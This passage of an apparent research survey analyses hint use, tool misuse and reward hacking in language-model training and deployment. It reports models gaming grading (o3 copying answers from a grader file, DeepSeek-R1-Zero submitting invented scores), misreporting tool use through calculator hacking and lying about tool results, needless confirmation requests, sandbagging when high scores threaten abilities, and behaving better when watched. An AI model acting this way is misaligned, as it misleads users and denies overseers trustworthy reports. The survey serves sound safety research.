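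Nemotron-1.5B averaged 55.5 percent on six mathematics tests before this training, 62.6 percent after training with hints gradually withdrawn, and 60.8 percent after training with hints throughout. Fang and colleagues attribute the 1.8-point gap to over-reliance on hints. That is plausible, but the model that kept its hints also had less practice at solving whole problems, which could produce the same gap.

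The difference of 1.8 points may also be partly chance. Fang and colleagues report scores of 60.4 and 58.8 for two runs in which the hints were the first quarter of each solution. The paper leaves unclear whether the runs differed in withdrawing the hints. If they did not, ordinary variation between training runs is nearly as large as the effect of withdrawal.

In another experiment, they trained the model with hints that contradicted the correct solution. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 54.5 to 50.6, still well above the starting model's 44.0. This suggests that much of the improvement over the starting model would probably have happened without useful hints. The model apparently learned to work around bad hints, since only correct final answers earned a reward.

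The table shows average unaided scores for the five methods. The tests differ between studies, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Model | Before training | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuRL | Llama-3.2-3B | 13.6 | 35.9 | 37.5 |
| NuRL | Qwen3-4B | 70.3 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| SAGE | Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.9 |
| SAGE | Qwen3-4B | 65.8 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
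| HiLL | Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| HiLL | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| QuestA | Nemotron-1.5B | 53.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| PieceHint | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 53.4 | 58.8 | 62.9 |

Hints improved unaided performance in every row, by between 0.8 and 4.1 points, whereas the Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot did worse unaided. That chatbot would give a full answer to anyone who asked. Most of the methods here give hints only on hard problems and leave the answer out of the hints, and the rest do one or the other. When Chen and colleagues dropped either restriction, unaided performance was worse.

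The table probably overstates how reliably hints help, because the researchers were testing methods they had designed and tuned to work. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones, and a larger model might copy answers more readily or need hints less.

None of these scores measures dependence directly, because a lower unaided score can mean either that a model learned to rely on hints or that it learned less. Researchers could separate the two by testing each trained model with and without hints. A dependent model would do well with hints and badly without them, while a model that had learned less would tend to do worse in both conditions. Researchers could also supply a misleading hint and see whether the model followed it.

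### Models that write hints into their own work

Training can also teach a model to produce something like a hint for itself. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) had a large model work through competition problems while a second model, acting as tutor, checked its progress against a reference solution. When the large model got stuck, the tutor deleted the failed part and inserted a hint, rewritten to sound like the large model's own thinking. If it stayed stuck, the tutor gave more explicit hints, and at the highest level carried out the missing step. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the finished text, including the hints.

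The large model often ignored the hints, which is roughly the reverse of hint abuse. It either ended its reasoning immediately or began the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and returned to its old approach. The researchers had to block such words briefly after each hint to make the model engage with it. Even so, the model kept ignoring or contradicting the hints on 370 of the 2,500 problems, and the researchers abandoned those.

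The small model learned more from the edited text than from the large model's unedited work. It solved 64.4 percent of recent AIME problems, compared with 60.6 percent, and its average score on olympiad proofs rose from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7. At difficult points, it also began to state a new approach in the style of the hints, and its next steps became less predictable. The model trained on unedited text didn't do this.

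These announcements are help the model gives itself, without the outside information a tutor provides, but they may still help by prompting it to try something different. It is unclear from the higher scores whether they do, because the edited text also contained solutions to problems the large model had failed to solve alone. A better test would be to remove the announcements from the small model's work and let it continue.

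### Who decides when help comes

A student who abuses hints chooses when to request them. In all of the experiments above, the training procedure or a second model decides when an outside hint appears. The experiments can therefore show whether hints leave a model with skill or dependence, but not whether the model would keep requesting hints until it got the answer if it could ask for them.

The usual rule is to give a hint after every rollout in a group fails. This gives the model no incentive to fail on purpose, because training discards the failed group or gives all of its rollouts the same score, so failing earns no credit for the later success with the hint. Maniktala and colleagues found no sign that students failed on purpose either.

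That would change if the model could request a hint partway through a rollout. Training would then reinforce the request along with the correct answer, as it already does with tool calls, whether or not the model had needed help.

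## Training experiments with tools: calls made for reward or for information

Training can judge a tool call by the information it returns rather than by whether the final answer is right. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early method for teaching a model to place calls in its own text, kept a call only if its result made the next few words of an existing passage easier to predict. Most developers now use reinforcement learning instead, which usually scores the final answer.

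### Calls that make the next words easier to predict

Schick and colleagues started with ordinary web text and GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. They showed the model a few examples of tool calls and had it propose calls for each passage. The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. The researchers ran every proposed call, filtered out the unhelpful ones, added the rest to the text and trained the model on it.

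The filter uses a loss, which is higher the less the model expects the words that follow:

L = −Σ *w_j* · log P(fragment *j*)

The sum runs over the next five word fragments, with weights *w_j* that fall from 0.33 to 0.07. L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss without the result, either with no call at all or with the bare call, whichever is smaller. The call stays if

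L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool.

One of their passages reads "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Before "29%", the model proposes dividing 400 by 1400, and the calculator returns 0.29. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.02 with no call, 0.03 with the call but no result, and 0.90 with the call and its result, and the probabilities of the other four fragments don't change. With natural logarithms, "29" contributes 1.17 to L⁻ and 0.04 to L⁺. The difference is 1.13, so the call passes a threshold of 1 but not 2.

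Including the bare call in L⁻ matters because a call can help even without its result. The text "400 / 1400" already suggests that a percentage is coming, and the filter does not credit the calculator for that. The calculation resembles the one for hint reliance, but a large value here counts in favour of the help because the model will still have its calculator later.

The filter measures predictability, which is only a rough guide to usefulness. Schick and colleagues give the example of an advertisement about catching a "fast train to success". The Wikipedia search returned an irrelevant passage about a 1971 song called "Fast Train", but the call still lowered the loss by 0.92. A useful call that looked up the length of the Nile lowered the loss by 2.08.

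The method might also allow a shortcut based on hindsight, though this is an inference and not a reported finding. The model proposes calls with the whole passage as input, including the words after the call. In the sentence "The prize went to Ortega, who had mapped the caves of northern Peru," it could place a call before "Ortega" to look up who mapped those caves. The result would contain the name and the call would pass, but a model writing the sentence from left to right would not yet have written the part about the caves. As in STaR, training would then use help that depended on already having the outcome.

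The filter excludes most needless calls from the training text. If the model already gave "29" a probability of 0.90, no result could improve that fragment's part of the loss by more than 0.04. When the trained model was in use, however, the researchers made calls much more frequent by starting one whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next fragments. On one set of factual questions, this raised the share with a call from 40 to 98 percent and the score from 47.8 to 53.5. Before the change, the model tended to call a tool on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and the change removed most of that selectivity. The method did not account for the resources each call used.

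### Searches that the answer doesn't depend on

Search agents, also called deep research agents, are models that answer a question through a series of searches. Developers often train them with the reward

R = λ · R_format + (1 − λ) · R_answer.

R_format rewards the agent for writing its calls in the required form, R_answer rewards a correct final answer, and λ sets the balance between them. If λ is 0.2, an agent that runs a well-formed search, ignores the results and answers correctly from memory gets the full reward of 1, while one that reads the results carefully but answers incorrectly because it trusts a bad source gets 0.2.

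Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, called the resulting behaviour tool-call hacking. Their definition covers each step of the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer. They apply the term only to tools that retrieve information, because an error in code or arithmetic is usually easy to notice.

Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with more tools than its original web search and page browser. During training its calls narrowed, until 94.6 percent were web searches and only 3.2 percent opened a page. They tracked this with normalised entropy,

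H = −Σ *p_i* log *p_i* / log *K*,

where *p_i* is the share of calls that go to tool *i* and *K* is the number of tools. Equal use of all tools gives 1, and use of a single tool gives 0. With three tools and shares of 94.6, 3.2 and 2.2 percent, H is about 0.22.

Ma and colleagues treat this narrowing as a sign of tool-call hacking, but it doesn't show that the agent ignored evidence. An agent could send every query to one good search engine and base every answer on the results, while another could spread its calls evenly over four tools and use none of what they return. The summaries in the search results may also have been enough to answer the questions. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, the retrained agent scored 50.3 and 61.2, compared with 52.8 and 59.7 for the original. The narrowing therefore suggests only that the agent got little from its new tools.

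Ma and colleagues found more direct evidence by replacing the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher often carried on as if it had found the information it had searched for. They say this happened consistently, but they give only one example and no rate.

### Replacing the evidence

To train an agent to use what it finds, Ma and colleagues make it state after each tool result whether the result was helpful and, if so, which numbered documents it relied on. The training program tests one of these statements in each rollout. If the agent called the result helpful, the program replaces the cited documents with text on an unrelated topic and measures the probability that the agent would still call the result helpful. The reward equals the drop in that probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives 0.7 and a fall from 0.9 to 0.88 gives 0.02. If the agent called the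 result unhelpful, the program instead inserts an invented passage that looks relevant, and the reward increases the further the probability rises.

This tests how well the agent judges the documents, but its final answer could still come from memory. An agent might learn to spot irrelevant text without using the relevant text. The invented passages could even teach it to trust anything that looks relevant. Testing only the answer would also be flawed, since an agent that knows the capital of Australia should answer "Canberra" whatever the search returns. Ma and colleagues partly address the gap between judging documents and using them by also rewarding valid citations and answers that the cited documents support.

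The new agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 54.9 and 68.3 on the same two sets of questions, ahead of the retrained DeepResearcher. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because the agent had first learned from worked examples by GPT-5. A version trained only on those examples scored lower, at 42.2 and 37.6.

The researchers also tested the agents on two sets of biomedical questions, with and without an additional tool that was deliberately irrelevant.

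| Questions | Agent | Without irrelevant tool | With irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | DeepResearcher | 38.9 | 31.8 |
| BioASQ | Proof-of-Use | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| PQArefEval | DeepResearcher | 42.1 | 37.6 |
| PQArefEval | Proof-of-Use | 48.7 | 48.3 |

On BioASQ, the irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's score by 7.1 points and the new agent's by 1.7. The new agent is clearly more robust, but DeepResearcher's drop is poor evidence that it ignores what its tools return. An agent that ignored every result would lose little from useless ones, except for the steps it used to get them. Merely listing a tool can also lower accuracy. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models answered 98.2 percent of questions correctly when they had no tool, but only 63.5 percent when they had one they didn't need. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, though it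 called the tool in just 7.8 percent of trials.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of six models that can zoom in on part of an image. It gives a clearer test because it replaced every close-up a model requested with one from elsewhere in the same image, then checked the final answers. The table shows accuracy on V*, a test with questions about small details in large pictures.

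| Model | No zoom tool | Requested close-ups | Wrong close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |

DeepEyes did equally well with the right close-ups, the wrong ones or none, so its calls contributed little or nothing to its score on this test. An earlier study, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), also found that changing the visual evidence had little effect on the answers of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. Thyme did gain 3 points from having the tool, but it kept 2 of them when the close-ups were wrong, so most of the gain apparently didn't come from the content of the close-ups.

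The bottom three models did use the close-ups, but less than the size of their drop in accuracy suggests. They often noticed that a close-up didn't match the request and asked again, and Mini-o3 reached its call limit in 85 percent of rollouts. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but remained well below normal.

Even a model that uses its tool can make many calls that add little. In 56 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, replacing a single close-up had almost no immediate effect on the model's preferred answer. In 64 percent, the model already strongly favoured the correct answer before it zoomed in. Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the final answer causes both problems, but they did not test this by training models with a different reward.

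*CodeV* (2025) uses a check that needs less computation, in which a second model judges whether any close-up shows the object in the question. This can catch a model that answers correctly after zooming in on the wrong place, but it would miss one that zooms in on the right place and then answers without using the close-up.

### Calls that a model doesn't need

Counting a model's tool calls can't show whether it merely wasted time or misrepresented its work. A model that knows the capital of Australia is Canberra, searches anyway, reads the result and answers "Canberra" has wasted time without misleading anyone. Calculator hacking, where a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, is more serious because the model gives a false account of what it did.

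*SMART* (2025) defines tool overuse as using tools for a task the model could have completed with its own knowledge. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, measured it on school arithmetic problems that models could usually solve alone. The models still made about one call per problem, and having the tool lowered their accuracy. Across six commercial and other leading models, average accuracy fell from 93.2 to 86.4 percent. A little of that drop comes from how the researchers chose the problems, because they selected them by the models' unaided scores, and lucky scores tend not to repeat.

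Part of the cause seems to be that models misjudge what they know. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved unaided in more than 90 percent of 1,024 attempts, but often made none on problems it almost never solved. Poor self-knowledge explains this more naturally than an attempt to look diligent, which would give the model little reason to skip the tool on the hardest problems.

A reward for correct answers alone also encourages unnecessary calls. Suppose a model solves a problem 95 percent of the time from memory and 95.1 percent with a calculator. If the reward doesn't penalize calls, using the calculator earns more on average, however small its advantage. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this kind of reward, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem, which was more than their estimate of the most calls a model would reasonably need.

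They then subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer, so a correct answer earned 0.90 after two calls and 0.70 after six. A wrong answer still earned −1. In tests, the 7-billion-parameter model made 67 percent fewer calls, and a 32-billion-parameter model made 61 percent fewer. Average accuracy fell by about one point for the smaller model and rose by about one point for the larger one, so most of the removed calls were probably unnecessary. But the smaller model lost 4 points on the 2024 AIME, where calculations are harder, so some of its calls may have been useful.

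An increase in tool calls isn't always wasteful. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's calls from less than one to about one per attempt at an arithmetic puzzle, and its accuracy also rose.

Efforts to reduce unnecessary tool calls can easily discourage useful ones too. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that instructions to use tools less also reduced calls on hard tasks, where the models needed them. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned what they are good for. Some developers have therefore designed milder penalties. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises only calls beyond the smallest number that has solved the same question, and *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows a task that needs four calls to use six before any penalty applies.

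Rewarding tool use directly has its own risks. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) gave a model extra reward for using the tools a problem required, and reported that reward hacking emerged during training.

A model can also learn to call a tool for a reason unrelated to the problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a model on 500 factual questions, which usually need a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need Python. They put a meaningless tag that looked like a web index number on every factual question. When they put the same tag on school arithmetic problems, the model searched the web on 40.1 percent of them, compared with 0.9 percent without the tag. Accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0 and 84.4 percent, so checking the final answers would hardly have revealed the unneeded searches.

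Tags that suggested Python had no comparable effect when placed on the mathematics problems. During training, the model had improved at the factual questions but not at the mathematics, and Yang and colleagues conclude that such habits form around tools a model has learned to use well. They removed the search habit by having a second model judge whether each call was necessary and applying a penalty of 0.5 for each unnecessary call. With this penalty, the model searched on 0.2 percent of the arithmetic problems, with or without the tag, and solved at least as many as before.

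*AutoTIR* (2025) applies a similar penalty whenever a model searches the web on a mathematics problem, even if its answer is right. This rule can be applied without a judge, but it would also penalize the occasional search for a formula the model couldn't recall.

### Exploits in longer tasks

A model can rely on a tool's output and still be gaming the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks where they could run commands, write Python and read files. In one task, the model had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte server log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 looked around the task folder, found a file meant for the grading program, and copied the answers from it in two calls. Its answer depended entirely on what the tool returned, so an evidence-replacement test would not have flagged it. Copying the file is much like copying a bottom-out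 hint, except that nobody offered the file as help.

The benchmark has four groups of tasks: processing data and training a small model on it, investigating server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each group has six steps, which a model can attempt separately or in a chain. The tested models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them. The table shows how often seven of the tested models used an exploit, on standard tasks and on harder versions with the same loopholes.

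| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder tasks, where an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the easier ones. Thaman concludes that exploits become attractive when honest work takes much longer than the shortcut. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable on their own, but an increase in all 13 models is unlikely to be chance.

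DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are the most informative pair because they share the same design and initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used exploits far more often than V3 in all four groups of tasks. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning encourages exploits but doesn't prove it, because the rest of their later training also differed.

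The very low rates should also be treated with caution. Thaman describes about 60 separately scored steps per model in each group of tasks, so a single exploit would produce a rate of about 1.7 percent, yet the reported rates for V3 in these groups are 0.4 to 0.8 percent. The gap between the two models is much larger than this discrepancy.

Thaman found the exploits by applying fixed rules to the log of commands and files, then checked some runs by hand. Of 50 flagged runs, 47 contained real exploits, and 50 unflagged runs contained none. The unflagged sample is small enough that up to about 6 percent of unflagged runs could still contain exploits, which is close to the average rate the rules found.

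Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by removing unnecessary files, varying intermediate results, checking each step and protecting the grading program. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Blocking exploits therefore did not visibly harm honest work, unlike delaying all help in a tutor. But the changes mostly removed opportunities to cheat, and the models may be just as ready to use a new loophole.

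Some exploits involved false results. In one task, R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, found that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented scores. Its reasoning described this as a practical way to produce a valid submission in limited time. Where models' reasoning was visible, 72 percent of exploits were explicitly justified, often in similar terms. The invented scores would mislead anyone who relied on them, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

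### What reinforcement learning changes

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared more pairs of models. They built eight settings that allowed specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. In one, a model must complete several written tasks, but the file for one task is empty and the scoring program checks only that every answer has the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring program and then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

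Specification gaming rose after reinforcement learning for reasoning in all four models tested, by 32 to 170 percent. The smallest increase was in a model that had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained this way. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in coding settings and rose by 43 percent elsewhere.

These comparisons are closer to a controlled test than the comparison of V3 and R1-Zero, since each later model started from the earlier one. They still don't separate a model's inclination to use an exploit from its ability to find one. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to find the exploit, much as a student who can't find the hint button can't abuse it.

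Raising a model's reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both low and high effort gamed more at high effort, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

Telling models not to use the particular exploit reduced gaming in all but one model, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated gaming in a setting about recording sales but worked less well in the coding settings, where models had to pass a test that expected a wrong answer. Developers would also rarely know every exploit in advance. The researchers couldn't see the leading models' training data, so they don't know whether those models had been rewarded for similar exploits or had learned a more general habit of looking for whatever scores well.

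## Deployed models: tool misuse measured in real use

Experiments show that training can teach models to misuse tools, but they do not measure how often deployed models do this. The best figures come from OpenAI, which has measured one such behaviour, calculator hacking, in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### A search that never happened

Calculator hacking, or passing off a calculation in the browser tool as a web search, first appeared with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Suppose a user asks how much a town has grown since 2010. The model recalls two population figures, sends 91,300 − 84,700 to the browser tool, and presents the answer, 6,600, as something it looked up. The subtraction is right, but the user can't tell that both figures came from the model's memory and may be out of date.

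In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI called this a new form of reward hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They don't describe the reward behind it. One plausible cause is a training signal that favoured answers in which the model had used its browser, since a calculation in the browser would then be rewarded as much as a search. The behaviour would then be closely related to tool-call hacking, except that the final number can depend on what the tool returns.

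OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, also classes the behaviour as deceptive, under the label "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Unlike a calculation, a search produces sources that the user can check.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers usually choose difficult prompts for safety tests, so the tests can't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast that rate from real users' conversations with an earlier model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply.

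GPT-5 Thinking labelled each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using written instructions for each kind. For deceptive behaviours, it could also read the reasoning that the new model wrote before answering. The share of replies it flagged was the forecast. After the release, the team used the same grading method on real conversations with the new model and compared the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, so the figures provide little evidence about tool misuse in long tasks.

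The team revised its simulation after GPT-5.4's release but fixed its forecasts before looking at the results. The table shows four of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
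| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

Lying about tools means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. GPT-5.4 did this in about one in 480 replies, compared with one in 2,800 for calculator hacking. Confirmation hacking means asking the user for needless confirmation or clarification instead of doing the task. It is the study's closest parallel to a student's unnecessary help requests, although a user who answers "yes, go ahead" doesn't give away a solution.

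The rate of calculator hacking more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, because the rates correspond to about 22 cases in the GPT-5.2 sample and about 250 in the GPT-5.4 sample. The absolute rates are less certain. A grader that wrongly flagged one honest reply in 10,000 would add 10 cases per 100,000, nearly the whole rate for GPT-5.2. Such errors would affect both models, so they can't easily explain the increase.

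The timing of the samples might explain some of it. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changes a model's standing instructions after release. The GPT-5.4 sample covers only two weeks in March.

### A forecast wrong by a factor of 21

The forecast implied that calculator hacking would fall 85 percent from GPT-5.2's observed rate. This forecast was the team's largest error for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, rather than to changes in what users asked.

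They separated the two causes by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation. This kept the requests the same, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. They then compared this result with the simulation based on GPT-5.2's conversations, where only the requests differed. The two errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (effect of different requests) × (effect of the simulation)

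For calculator hacking, the left-hand side is 1.7 / 35.2, or about 0.05. Different requests changed each category's rate by a factor of about 2.5 at most, so they could not have reduced the forecast below about 0.4 of its proper value. The simulation must therefore account for a factor of 0.12 or less. Even with the right conversations, it would have found no more than about 4 cases per 100,000, compared with 35 in real use.

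The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, which they have since corrected. They don't say which difference suppressed calculator hacking. Calculator hacking depends on one kind of call to the browser tool, so a small change in how that tool worked could plausibly have made it rare. A model can lie about any tool, which may be why the forecast for lying about tools was only 4 percent too low.

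Across all the releases, when a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4 they did no better overall than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Leaving out calculator hacking would have made the two methods almost equal under the team's scoring rule.

The forecasting error also shows that it is risky to treat a forecast as reassurance. In March, OpenAI wrote that its early estimates suggested very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. Calculator hacking and lying about tools then rose to more than three times their GPT-5.2 rates, though both remained rare.

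The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour did better. When the team applied it to a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have discovered the behaviour before any user encountered it. This is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour, and the team already knew about the problem when it ran the test.

Nobody outside OpenAI has measured these rates in the same way, because only the company has the conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a substitute available to outsiders, WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which the graders rely on to tell a deliberate false claim from a mistake.

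### Later models

OpenAI's newer reports suggest that calculator hacking has declined, but they contain forecasts and tests rather than new rates from real use. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that some rates of deceptive behaviour would be higher than GPT-5.4's and others lower, and warned that the estimates were probably biased. OpenAI then changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check those forecasts after the release.

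In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported no calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three new models. It also forecast about 30 percent fewer false claims of completed work than with GPT-5.5. The improved simulation is more trustworthy than the one that failed for GPT-5.4. When OpenAI used it to recreate GPT-5.5's conversations, the median error across deceptive and similar behaviours was a factor of 1.5. But a median can hide a large error in one category, and most of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were also fairly close.

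OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test of a similar kind of deception. The model gets a task that would normally need a web search but has no working search tool, and the test counts how often the final answer doesn't disclose this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions its own products use to discourage such deception, so the result can't be converted into a rate for real use.

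The company also simulated Astra's work on 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex. A monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Less serious flags, including those for reward hacking, were also less common. But Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does, so part of the decrease could come from misconduct that the monitor missed.

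### Tests and real conversations

Another advantage of simulated conversations over ordinary tests is that they look like real use. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each transcript came from a test or a real conversation. Depending on the group of tests, the copies identified 98.9 to 100 percent of the test transcripts as tests. They also misclassified 5.38 percent of real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or wanted help with a school assignment.

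The classifier mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. A model may recognise a test when asked without having thought about it while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
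|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| SWE-Bench programming tasks | 100% | 29.06% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |

The difference is clearest on the AIME problems. The classifier labelled nearly all of them as tests, yet GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about grading or monitoring while solving them. Metagaming was more than 600 times as common in tests for reward hacking as in real conversations. A developer who relied only on those tests would be studying the model in conditions that almost never occur in real use.

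A model can also think about a grader without changing what it does, so another monitor rated how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 72.7 in tests for reward hacking and 0.08 in real conversations. Most of that gap exists because metagaming is rare in real use. If replies without metagaming scored zero, the remaining replies would average about 96 in the tests and 67 in real conversations. When GPT-5.2 did metagame in real conversations, the monitor usually found that this affected its decisions.

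However, the monitor was interpreting the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal why the model acted. To show that oversight changes behaviour, researchers would need to give a model the same task with and without signs that someone is checking.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes an early version of its o3 model that was instructed not to use code for its calculations. The model considered using it anyway, reasoned that somebody could inspect the tool call, and decided to obey. If that reasoning guided the decision, the model might disobey when it believes nobody is looking, much as students in Baker's classrooms went back to gaming the software once the teacher had walked away.

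Reasoning about oversight, or metagaming, doesn't always go with better behaviour. In the same test, the model reads that a high score will have unwelcome consequences for it, such as losing some of its abilities. Between the early version of o3 and the released one, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent of attempts, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misconduct from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight in that test or had only stopped writing it down.

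Simulated conversations may also be losing some of their advantage as models improve. In the simulated Codex tasks, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work. Among the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags for serious misconduct. Its written suspicions therefore don't explain its better record, though it could still have behaved better because it suspected a test without writing that down.

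## Using tutoring-style detectors to monitor models

No published study appears to have run a gaming detector from tutoring software on a language model's transcripts. The case for doing so depends on how closely tutoring logs match model transcripts, and on the tools AI researchers have built to catch reward hacking, some of which work much like gaming detectors.

A model's transcript contains much of what a tutor's log does, including the order of the calls, the text of each query, what came back, and the final answer. It usually doesn't show whether each step was correct, because nobody has divided the task into steps and written hints for them. But it may include the model's written reasoning. A tutor's log never includes the student's reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues had to ask ten students to think aloud to learn what they were thinking.

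### Which student features carry over

| Measured in a student | Nearest measure in a model | When an honest model might do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before asking for a hint | Reasoning written before a tool call | It needs a fact it can't know, such as today's exchange rate, and searches at once |
| Repeated quick guesses on one step | Repeated submissions to a checker | It is fixing a program one error message at a time |
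| Copying a bottom-out hint | Copying an answer from a tool's output | The user asked it to look the answer up |
| Estimated knowledge of the skill | Success rate without the tool | It checks an answer it knows because a mistake would be costly |

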